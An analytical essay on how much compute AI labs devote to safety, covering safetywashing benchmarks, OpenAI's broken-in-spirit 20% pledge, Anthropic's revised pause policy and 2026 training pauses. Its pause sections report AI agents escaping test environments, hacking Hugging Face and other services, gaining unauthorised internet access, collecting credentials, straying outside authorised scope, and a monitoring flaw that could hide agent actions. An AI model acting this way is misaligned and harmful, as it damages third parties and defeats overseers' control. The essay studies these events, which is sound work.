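AI agents could increase the demand for safety compute much more. In the April 2026 trial in which nine of them worked on an open-ended safety problem, the score was the share of a performance gap between a weak model and a strong one that a method closed:

*share recovered = (score reached − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score − weak model's score)*

If the weak model scored 60 and the strong one 80, the agents' 97% would correspond to a score of 79.4 and the human researchers' 23% to a score of 64.6.

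According to The Next Web, the agents used $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. At $500,000 a year each, the two researchers would have cost about $19,000 in salaries for the week they spent on the problem. A lab that moves safety research from people to agents will therefore need more compute even if its total spending on safety stays the same.

This problem suited agents. Humans chose it and wrote the scoring rules, and Claude then designed every experiment, according to the blog of the marketing firm Winsome Marketing. The blog also reports Anthropic's caveat that the findings didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The trial is good evidence that agents can search quickly and cheaply for a better score, but much weaker evidence that they can produce methods that make a frontier model safer. Checking a method on such a model would presumably cost far more than $18,000.

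Agents are improving quickly, though. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, by the company's own rating. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. Fifteen months later they had nearly mastered it. An agent that can't reproduce existing research is unlikely to be much use for new research, which is harder.

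At $22.50 an hour, $0.36 billion would keep about 3,600 agents working continuously for six months. Assigning all of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform to safety work for the same period would cost about $3 billion. That is eight times the current estimate and half of what the company spent on research compute in the first half of 2026. If a lab can find enough useful safety problems for agents to work on, safety could become a substantial reason to buy chips.

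However, people may not be able to keep up with the results. The current estimate of $0.36 billion would pay for almost 20,000 projects the size of the April trial. If a researcher needed 20 hours to check each one, checking them all would take about 400 people working full-time for half a year. Agents could do some of the checking, but someone would first have to establish that they were reliable, which is a problem safety researchers are still trying to solve. Until then, the number of trusted reviewers might limit a lab's safety research long before the supply of chips does.

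Labs' AI agents also need supervision, whatever they are working on. In August, the monitor that screens the actions of Anthropic's agents blocked about one in 47,000 decisions. A second monitor reads the records of finished work and flags about 100,000 of them a week, of which roughly 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers, IT之家 reports.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what this monitoring costs, or whether the 6% includes it. The overheads of the filters suggest a rough range. If 30,000 agents cost $3 billion for half a year, monitoring them would cost $30 million at 1% overhead and about $700 million at 23.7%. Since most of the agents do capability work, a lab that automates its research faster has to buy more safety compute to maintain the same supervision. It would be odd to count this as a safety reason for expanding, since the expansion created the need.

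### Whether a small share is enough

Six percent might be enough. Business Today reports Anthropic's view that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. A researcher who spends a month deciding what would count as evidence of deception, for example, uses almost no compute. Judging by the costs of Gemma Scope and the April trial, a few hundred million dollars could also pay for a great many experiments.

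But spending would also be low if safety research were underfunded. If researchers know they won't get 10,000 chips for an experiment, they will design one that needs 100, and safety research will then look cheap in the accounts. Most of the examples above come from work designed to fit the computing power available, so they can't show what researchers would have done with more.

The best evidence of whether safety teams have enough compute would be a record of the requests that their lab turned down. Suppose two labs each give safety 6% of their research compute. At the first, the safety team gets every chip it asks for and leaves some idle, while at the second, it asks for three times as much and waits weeks for a reply. Both labs would publish the same figure, although 6% is enough for the first team's programme and much too small for the second's. It would help if labs also published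 how much compute their safety teams requested, how long they waited, and what they would do with twice as much. Press accounts of Anthropic's measurements include none of this. Teams might exaggerate their requests if they knew the totals would be published, but a lab would still find it hard to explain away a long list of specific experiments it had refused to run.

Under Gan's model, safety should get over a third of all compute at the start, far more than the 4% estimated for Anthropic. That is a reason to take underfunding seriously, but only as far as one trusts Gan's assumptions. Larsen and Dean's sketch suggests a smaller need. When their hypothetical lab slows down, capability research falls from about two-thirds of its compute to 20%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Although the plan is designed to make AI safer, roughly 32 of the 46 percentage points freed from capability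 research go to serving customers. The plan works mainly by limiting capability research, which doesn't require a lab to buy anything.

The 6% also leaves out the cost of having a frontier model to study. Anthropic, in its research agenda for the Anthropic Institute, extends the argument for close contact with such models from safety to research on their effects on security, the economy and society. How much this adds to the bill depends on which costs one assigns to safety:

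| What safety has to pay for | Cost for half a year | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work only | $0.36 billion | 6% |
| Safety work and final training runs | $0.95 billion | 16% |
| Safety work and everything needed to reach the frontier | $5.93 billion | 100% |

The middle row assumes that final runs take 10% of research compute. That is Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, so the row is only a rough guide to Anthropic. The bottom row includes all the experiments from which the lab learned how to build its models, and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

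Which row is right depends on the lab. If a lab would have trained the model for its customers anyway, giving its safety team access adds almost nothing, and the top row shows the extra computing used for safety. If the lab exists only to study frontier models, and sells them to pay for the research, the bottom row is closer. A team that can work on another company's model needs only enough chips for its own experiments.

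## Whether safety research can be told apart from capability research

Any figure for safety's share of a lab's compute depends on which work counts as safety work. Analysts can sort research by why the lab did it or by what it changed in the model. Outsiders can't easily check a lab's reasons, but they can test whether a safety score moves separately from general ability. If the two move together, a lab can use the score to present ordinary capability progress as safety progress, which is called *safetywashing*.

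### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues ran this test on dozens of language models in *Safetywashing* (2024). For their main results they used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

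Next they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make a combined score vary as much as possible from model to model:

*capability score = w₁ × benchmark 1 + w₂ × benchmark 2 + … + w₁₂ × benchmark 12*

This one score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' test results, because a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A tiny Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

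Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, the Spearman correlation, is 100% for identical rankings, 0% for unrelated ones and −100% for opposite ones. They repeated this with estimated training compute in place of the capability score. The table gives some of their results, and a positive number means more capable models looked safer.

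| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Supervising AI on questions too hard for most people | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Equal treatment of different groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
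| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation with the capability score below 40% as low. At the high end, the 70.8% figure implies a correlation of about 84% for a typical capability benchmark, since 0.84 squared is roughly 0.71. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to that, so they behave much like ordinary capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability.

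Training a larger model can raise its TruthfulQA score while making it more useful to a terrorist, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology.

A small change in how researchers score a test can decide whether it measures safety or capability. Suppose two weather forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, meaning that it rains on 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance. One always says 50%, and the other always says either 90% or 10%. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives the first 0.25 and the second 0.09. The second scores better because they know more about the weather, not because they are more honest about their uncertainty. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

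### When a larger model improves the score

Suppose that, across many models, scores on a safety benchmark follow the rule 40 + 5 × capability. A lab's last model had a capability of 4 and scored 60. Its new, larger model has a capability of 6 and scores 70. The lab announces 10 points of safety progress and asks investors for another 2,000 chips so that its safety team can continue.

But the rule already predicted 70 from the model's capability. A lab with no safety team could have trained the same model and expected the same score, so the 10-point gain is no reason to credit the safety team. If the new model had scored 76, something other than capability would have to explain 6 of the 16 points, and the team could reasonably claim credit for those.

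The lab was going to train the larger model anyway in order to sell it, so the safety benefit didn't lead it to order more chips. This is true even if larger models are safer, which the lab might give as a reason to count the chips for training them as safety chips.

Something similar happens with models that plan a robot's actions. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) treats the share of safe plans as roughly the share that a robot can carry out, multiplied by a measure of how well the model avoids danger. Suppose a small model scores 40% on the first and 45% on the second, so 18% of its plans are safe. If a larger model scores 80% and 50%, 40% of its plans are safe, but that share would have risen to 36% even if the model were no better at avoiding danger. Across 18 open models, the paper found that the ability to avoid danger improved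 only about a sixth as fast as the ability to plan.

Correlations across models are hard to interpret because more capable models tend to be newer, and labs have usually given newer models more safety training too. Some of TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation could therefore come from safety research done alongside scaling. The correlation with training compute has the same problem, since the labs with the most compute could also fund the most safety work.

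A cleaner test is to apply a safety method to one model and compare its scores before and after. Ren and colleagues consider this test a weak safeguard in practice, because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers start quoting its scores across models of different sizes. They prefer benchmarks designed to have a low correlation with capabilities. For judging a request for chips, though, few tests are better than the before-and-after comparison.

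### What newer models have changed

The general finding also holds for newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to rankings on capability benchmarks than to one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

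One example is BBQ, which is often the only bias test in a commercial model's release documents. It includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

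Honesty can be measured separately from ability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models a reason to lie about a fact, then asked about the same fact several times without that pressure. They counted a model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted the answers it gave without pressure, even if those answers were wrong. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Adding training compute would therefore be a poor way to make a model more honest.

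Resistance to misuse also depends on more than capability. In tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another model released within six months of it. The institute attributes such differences mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into defences. This supports a separate safety budget much better than a rising TruthfulQA score does, though the effort includes staff as well as chips.

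The most recent models fit the same pattern on at least one test. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models deal with human rights in everyday situations, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the harm measure, where a higher score is safer.

But permanently labelling each subject as safety or capability research would be a mistake. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but that in the next generation the larger model was slightly less so. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a family of image-reading models in which the largest relied on language shortcuts far less than a smaller one (4.7% against 27.5%) but was more sycophantic about images (95.3% against 72.4%).

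Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents and found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models. It also found that always answering "unsafe" on one of these tests earned a better headline score than five of 21 real models. A lab could therefore change the correlation it reports by choosing which models and metric to use.

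Safety also has several components, so a lab can't report it as a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks on 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

### How an alignment method became a product

Learning from human feedback is the clearest historical case of overlap between safety and capability research. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train models to summarize text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text. They argued that GPT-3 was misaligned because predicting text is a different aim from following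 a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. The team then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adjust GPT-3 until the reward model scored its answers highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

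This used very little compute compared with training GPT-3, which had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day). Learning from the written examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the original training. On H100s running at 40% of peak and rented for $2.50 an hour each, the reinforcement learning would cost about $9,000 and GPT-3's training about $550,000. These figures leave out the contractors' pay and earlier experiments.

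The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The safety results were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased, and it was much more toxic when prompted to be toxic. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, which makes it a better product for a company selling access to it, whether or not it is safer.

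OpenAI's Alignment team carried out the project, but the team tested the models on prompts from OpenAI's customers, who were already using them. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for those customers' tasks, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. Later in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with the same basic method, and other labs came to rely on the method for their chatbots too.

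InstructGPT also shows that the correlation method can miss the effect of a widely adopted technique. By 2024 every chat model that Ren, Basart and their co-authors compared had been through some training to follow instructions. A technique that improves all the models by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged, so it has no effect on the correlation. The 78.7% for MT-Bench is therefore consistent with alignment research having improved every model. The figure is probably high because most of the differences that remained once every lab had adopted the technique came from capability.

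### Useful work can still be sincere

Safety researchers can be sincere even when their work sells. A product that doesn't do what its owner wants is not very useful, and an AI agent that nobody can control is both dangerous and hard to sell. The InstructGPT team wanted this overlap between safety and usefulness. Their training made the model worse on some standard tests, an effect they called an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, because they feared that labs wouldn't adopt a method with a high tax. A researcher who cared only about safety would therefore have good reason to look for methods that also improve the product.

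That is a good defence of the researchers, but it does not support citing safety as a reason to raise money. The more a method helps customers, the less a lab needs a safety reason to pay for it. Even if the stated purpose of InstructGPT was entirely sincere, OpenAI would still have had a commercial reason to fund the work.

Some safety work overlaps much less with capability research. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could help someone do, but don't improve the model. A UK AI Security Institute study found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet. A lab could learn from that result that it needs stronger safeguards, but couldn't sell it as a product feature.

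Even here the separation isn't complete, because testers have to get the best performance they can from a model to find out what a determined attacker could do. The institute spent two weeks improving the software that lets a model use tools for cyber tasks, and it made two gains that a product team would also want. The model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved software could match a basic version's results while processing about 13% as much text.

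Protecting a model's weights, the files that contain its parameters, is another example of work that improves safety without making the model more capable. Anyone who steals the weights can probably remove the model's refusals cheaply and switch off any outside monitoring, as people already do with openly released models. The developer can't fix the stolen copy. But the lab also has a commercial reason to protect files that were so expensive to produce, and the work presumably needs guards, engineers and locked-down computers more than AI chips.

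### Which work can be separated

The table sorts the main kinds of work by both tests. The judgments about purpose are less certain, because they depend on whether the work has an obvious commercial use.

| Kind of work | Separable by purpose? | Separable by effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Running dangerous-capability tests | Mostly | Yes, apart from methods for getting the best performance |
| Defences against jailbreaks | Partly, since customers and regulators also want them | Yes |
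| Reducing lying and sycophancy | Partly | Often, if the test separates honesty from knowledge |
| Securing model weights | No, since they are also valuable property | Yes |
| Supervising AI on questions too hard for people | Often | Not with question-answering benchmarks |
| Learning from human feedback in 2022 | Largely | No |
| Training today's chatbots to be helpful and follow instructions | No | No |

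The last two rows describe much the same technique. In 2022 an alignment team was using it to test a research idea, and now a lab would need it to sell a chatbot. Safety research can therefore start out with a purpose that distinguishes it from capability research and lose that distinction once it succeeds, even if the work itself stays the same.

A lab that wants chips specifically for safety would have the strongest case in the rows where the effect is separable and the work uses a lot of compute. Defences against jailbreaks are a plausible example, since making a model larger doesn't automatically provide them. The lab could support its case by publishing one model's results before and after the safety work, along with the compute it used. Benchmarks and statements of purpose would do little to help in the bottom row, because the lab would do the same training even without a safety team.

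## Whether labs kept safety commitments that cost them something

A safety promise is better evidence of a lab's priorities if keeping it would use up chips, delay a product or lose sales, because outsiders can then see whether the lab keeps it anyway. In 2023 OpenAI promised a share of its compute to safety research, and Anthropic promised to stop training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta held back training runs or models and gave safety or security as a reason.

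### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

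The plan needed a lot of compute because the team hoped to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to align stronger systems. But OpenAI gave no calculation leading to 20%, so the figure doesn't show whether that share would be enough. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, urging successful machine learning researchers to switch to alignment. A reserved supply of scarce chips would have been a good reason to join, so the pledge could help OpenAI recruit before it had to supply the compute.

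Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received close to that share. Kahn's half-dozen sources said that the team's regular quarterly budget was far below 20% and that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra "flex" compute between budgets.

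The sources were anonymous, and people who have just lost a dispute over resources aren't neutral. They also had good reason to hide their names, since under OpenAI's separation agreements at the time, former staff who criticized the company could lose their shares. Their account fits what Leike said publicly, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The article seems to be the closest thing to a public record of a safety team's refused compute requests at any frontier lab.

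Kahn's sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and the staff forced the board to take Altman back. The team had then lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Office politics could explain much of the shortage if the five are right, but if the other source is right, OpenAI never budgeted for the pledge.

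Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by thanking Leike and describing their approach, which favored testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. They may have sincerely concluded that the Superalignment team's research was a poor use of chips. They didn't withdraw the pledge, though that conclusion would have been a respectable reason to do so.

### How the promise shrinks

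One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 compute every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The difference is large because the pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its total compute was growing fast.

In this example, the fleet can do 100 units of computing in the first year, and its capacity triples every year after that. The table compares these readings with a more generous one, in which safety gets a fifth of the lab's capacity at the time. Percentages are shares of that year's capacity.

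| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the current fleet | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 units |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, held throughout | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 units |
| One total of 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 units |
| One total of 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 units |

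The first reading doesn't match what OpenAI wrote, though it is probably how many people understood it. It amounts to 40 times as much computing as either of the last two. Even the second amounts to only 2% of the lab's total computing over the four years.

OpenAI's compute actually grew faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that it increased seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a fifth of the earlier fleet would be about 1.2% of the later one. "Secured" might also include capacity that OpenAI had ordered by July 2023 but not yet received, which would make the promise somewhat larger.

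In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, as it had pledged, and if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it did dedicate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported, but he gave no current percentage. Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, and Altman repeated this in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

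OpenAI was right that the chips were never reserved for one team. The 2023 announcement called the Superalignment team the company's main research bet but expected many teams to contribute. However, it limited the 20% to the alignment of superintelligence, and described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Altman's post referred instead to "safety efforts" across the whole company, which could include those products, so teaching ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests might now count towards the 20%. The post also left out the words "secured to date", which made the commitment sound larger than the original, although the broader scope made it easier to meet.

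The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise by using a tiny share of its present fleet in the last few months. There is strong evidence that it broke the spirit of the pledge, but a breach of the wording is much harder to show, because the pledge required so little and the company has published no figures to check it against. The promise was also a weak signal of commitment to safety, since a growth lab could have made it at almost no cost.

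### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to the dangers a model could pose, included a promise to pause training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic rolled this back in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

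Anthropic's reason was that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the others kept going, the less careful labs would set the pace. This is the argument that careful labs need to lead, applied to a promise Anthropic made when it was much smaller.

The new condition weakens the promise most when the race is close. A lab with a six-month lead can stop training for three months and still be in front, but a two-week lead would soon be lost. In the racing model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the leader cuts its precautions when its rival is close behind. If every lab adopted Anthropic's condition, the leaders of a tight race could all keep training, and each could truthfully give the others as its reason.

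The timing also looks bad. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, so a pause would cost far more than it would have in 2023. Critics could reasonably say that the company kept the promise only until it became expensive. In September 2026, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and accused both of developing more capable systems irresponsibly, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.

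Anthropic can fairly say in its defence that it changed the text before it had publicly broken the promise, and that anyone can compare the versions. OpenAI left its text unchanged but, on Kahn's evidence, didn't fund the commitment. A promise that a lab would abandon under pressure also protects nobody, and may do harm if governments rely on it. But the change confirmed that Anthropic could remove its strongest commitment by editing its own policy, without the consent of anyone who had trusted it. Investors and regulators should probably treat the current version as a description of what the company expects to do.

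### What the labs held back in 2026

By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some training, promise or no promise. The table lists the main cases.

| Lab and what it held back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same incident, and rapid progress in its internal research | Until 28 August |
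| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access in September | At most 11 days |
| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests | No fixed end |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training and some cybersecurity tests | Its models entered real organizations' systems during tests | Several weeks |
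| Anthropic: the start of training for a new model | The company wanted better protection against theft | More than a month |
| Meta: a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |

On 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's two-week pause, during which smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said it used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It restarted the largest run ten days later but kept holding back some smaller experiments, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*.

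OpenAI had already slowed work on its Astra model because of what the model might be able to do in a cyberattack. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its models over cyber risk. AFP reported that a limited rollout began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had not given a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the company lost.

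The September pause was broader but shorter. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI traced the trigger to 20 September and stopped training, evaluations, and most internal use of its strongest models with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Training resumed on 1 October.

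It is hard to know whether the work done during these pauses was enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organizations that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

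Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Mark Zuckerberg had mentioned Meta's delay two weeks earlier, in an interview covered by ETV Bharat in which he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The example suited his argument, since a lab that delays its own model when necessary has less need of rules that slow everyone down. It is weak evidence of what Meta gave up, because it includes neither the length of the delay nor a planned release date.

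Anthropic was slower to tell the public about its pause. On 19 August, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in late July. Some of that pause had probably taken place by 19 August. Anthropic may have meant only that it didn't need a pause as broad as OpenAI's, but readers of the first report would have got the wrong idea.

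According to the S-1, a contractor's test environment allowed internet access that the instructions prohibited, and four Anthropic models got into real systems during exercises that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The Indian Express reports that in one case an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blamed the configuration and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight or worked together.

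### What the labs gave up

A pause costs a lab the revenue from any product it delays, plus the value of chips that stand idle. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, as in 2025, two weeks of research compute cost about $1 billion, which is a rough upper limit on the loss from idle chips. But the August pause stopped only some of the research, and OpenAI could presumably use many of the chips for smaller runs or for customers, so its loss was probably well below that limit.

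The same goes for Anthropic's delayed training run. Customers already wanted more compute than the company had, so chips reserved for the run could earn money in the meantime. The larger cost would come if the new model reached customers a month late, which could be expensive because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models. How expensive depends on whether the company made up the time elsewhere, which apparently isn't clear from the filing.

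Some permanent costs may be larger than the cost of the pauses. OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute. If that overhead applied to all of the estimated $25 billion of research compute, it would cost $5 billion a year, about five times the upper limit for a two-week stop. The monitoring probably covers less than that, and OpenAI may find methods that use less compute, as Anthropic did for its filters. But a lab with a 20% overhead needs 20% more chips to do the same work, or has to do about 17% less work if its chip supply is fixed.

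Monitoring is one of the clearest ways safety could add to a lab's demand for compute. Because the lab must keep paying for it, monitoring is also a better signal than a single pause, provided outsiders can see that it is still running.

Enforcing ordinary rules can be expensive too. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates and until it restricts them. Some of the violations, such as reselling access, may not be dangerous. But the company acknowledges in the filing that it would lose revenue by cutting these customers off sooner. If it published how quickly it acted on dangerous misuse, outsiders could test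 its priorities without waiting for the next incident.

### Why a commercial lab might also pause

A company whose accounting software broke into other companies' computers would stop and fix it even if its managers had never thought about AI safety, because victims could sue, customers could leave, and the government would want an explanation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products. That demand came too late to cause the summer pauses, but lawyers at both labs could already foresee trouble.

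Liability therefore explains quite well why labs paused after break-ins, but it explains the scope of the pauses less well. OpenAI could have repaired the test environment that failed and continued its largest training run elsewhere, but it held the run until new requirements were in place. That suggests OpenAI was concerned about what the next model might do, as well as about the damage already done. But a cautious commercial lab might make the same choice, since another attack a month later would be far more expensive than the first.

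OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra has an even simpler commercial explanation. An agent that doesn't stay within its authorized scope is a poor product for businesses that give it passwords and customer files. The decision alone doesn't show whether OpenAI acted for safety, for sales or for both. Delaying a model that customers liked and that was dangerous only to other people would be better evidence of a safety motive. The slowed work on Astra comes closer to this, because some paying customers could value skill in cyberattacks.

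Publicity is a plausible motive where a lab announced its restraint early. OpenAI voluntarily told the US administration about Astra's delay, and the news made OpenAI look responsible just after its agents had attacked another company. Publicity explains little about Anthropic's delayed training run, which became widely known only through the S-1 filed in October. But that delay has a strong commercial explanation, because a frontier model's weights are valuable property as well as dangerous in the wrong hands.

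The pauses are still evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic will accept moderate delays after a visible failure. Both held back for weeks during intense competition, when a lab that cared only about the next quarter would have hurried back to full speed. No pause in the table lasted long enough to seriously endanger either company's position at the frontier, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether a lab would accept that risk. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November, and Amodei's promise that day to take as long as safety requires will be more expensive to keep than anything the company did in the summer.

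### OpenAI's postponed listing

In September, Altman also gave safety as a reason for OpenAI not to sell shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that society had to contend with the models at each level of capability, and that the company needed to be free to make decisions that weren't obviously good for its shareholders. In the same interview, he called a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade unacceptable. If he believes the risk is anywhere near that high, he has good reason to put off taking on thousands of new shareholders who want growth.

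But OpenAI had been moving towards a later date for months. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) gives most of the timeline. On 8 June OpenAI announced its confidential filing and said that a listing might be a while away, because some things it wanted to do were likely to be easier as a private company. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company "will be a public company in 2027", and possibly sooner if business kept improving.

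The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards going public in 2027, and that a top consideration was SpaceX's offering, according to Ma. SpaceX's shares jumped at first and then fell quickly. The wider market was volatile in June and still was in September, when the war with Iran was pushing up oil prices and inflation forecasts. A company hoping for a valuation of about $1 trillion had good reason to wait for better conditions.

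So safety can have changed little more than the small chance of an early listing that Friar had left open. OpenAI lost little in the short run by giving up that chance, because it had raised $122 billion in March, which Friar said gave it flexibility. Altman's reason would have been much stronger evidence if markets had been calm or if OpenAI had needed the money.

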